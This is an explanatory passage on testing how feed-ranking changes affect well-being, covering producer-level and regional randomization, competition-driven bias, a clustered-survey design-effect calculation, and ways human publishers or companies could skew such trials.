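Milli and colleagues mainly checked whether their measure's estimates made sense together. They didn't judge it by engagement because they had designed it to differ from engagement. They recommended further checks, including whether the measure predicts users' survey answers about what they value. They also argued that no formula can recover value from a platform that records only clicks, so platforms must first give people better ways to say what they think.

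### Randomizing producers or whole regions

All the tests above assign users to groups, so they miss most of how a ranking change affects what producers post. A platform could instead assign producers to groups. It might raise the scores of calm posts from a random half of news pages and see whether those pages start to publish more of them.

Producers compete for the same readers, so the test would probably exaggerate how much pages change. Suppose a calm post usually reaches 10,000 people. During the test, it might reach 14,000 on a page with the bonus and 6,000 on a page without it, because posts with the bonus push the others down the feed. If every page had the bonus, the same post might reach only 11,000, so the reward for calm posts would be smaller after the real launch than during the test. A publisher that owned pages in both groups could also move its angriest posts to the pages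 without the bonus. The pages with the bonus would then seem to have improved, although the publisher's total output was the same.

Randomizing whole regions, like the test across countries suggested earlier, reduces this problem because local pages compete mostly with each other. It would also capture effects on people who don't use the platform, which matter for what Stray calls community well-being. He points out that a community's well-being is more than the sum of its members' satisfaction. The cost is precision, since people in one region share the same news, economy and politics:

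effective number of people = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people surveyed, m is the number in each region, and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between regions. With 10,000 people in each of 40 regions and a ρ of 0.01, a survey of 400,000 people is about as informative as one of 4,000 people drawn independently. It could reliably detect only effects of about 0.09 standard deviations or more, and ranking changes usually produce smaller effects than that.

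Surveying the same regions before the change would let researchers compare how much each region's answers changed. A 2020 engineering standard on AI and well-being proposes a similar design, which compares users with non-users before and after a change. Stray considered this design promising but knew of no published example.

Regional tests can also be manipulated. A political party that found out which regions were in the trial could soften its posts there until the trial ended, and a company could start the trial just after a bitter election, when tempers would have cooled anyway. Comparison regions would reveal the effect of timing if the election had been equally bitter everywhere. An outside body could also choose the regions at random and set the dates and survey questions in advance, but it would have to keep the list of regions secret from people who monitor their traffic professionally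 and might notice the change.
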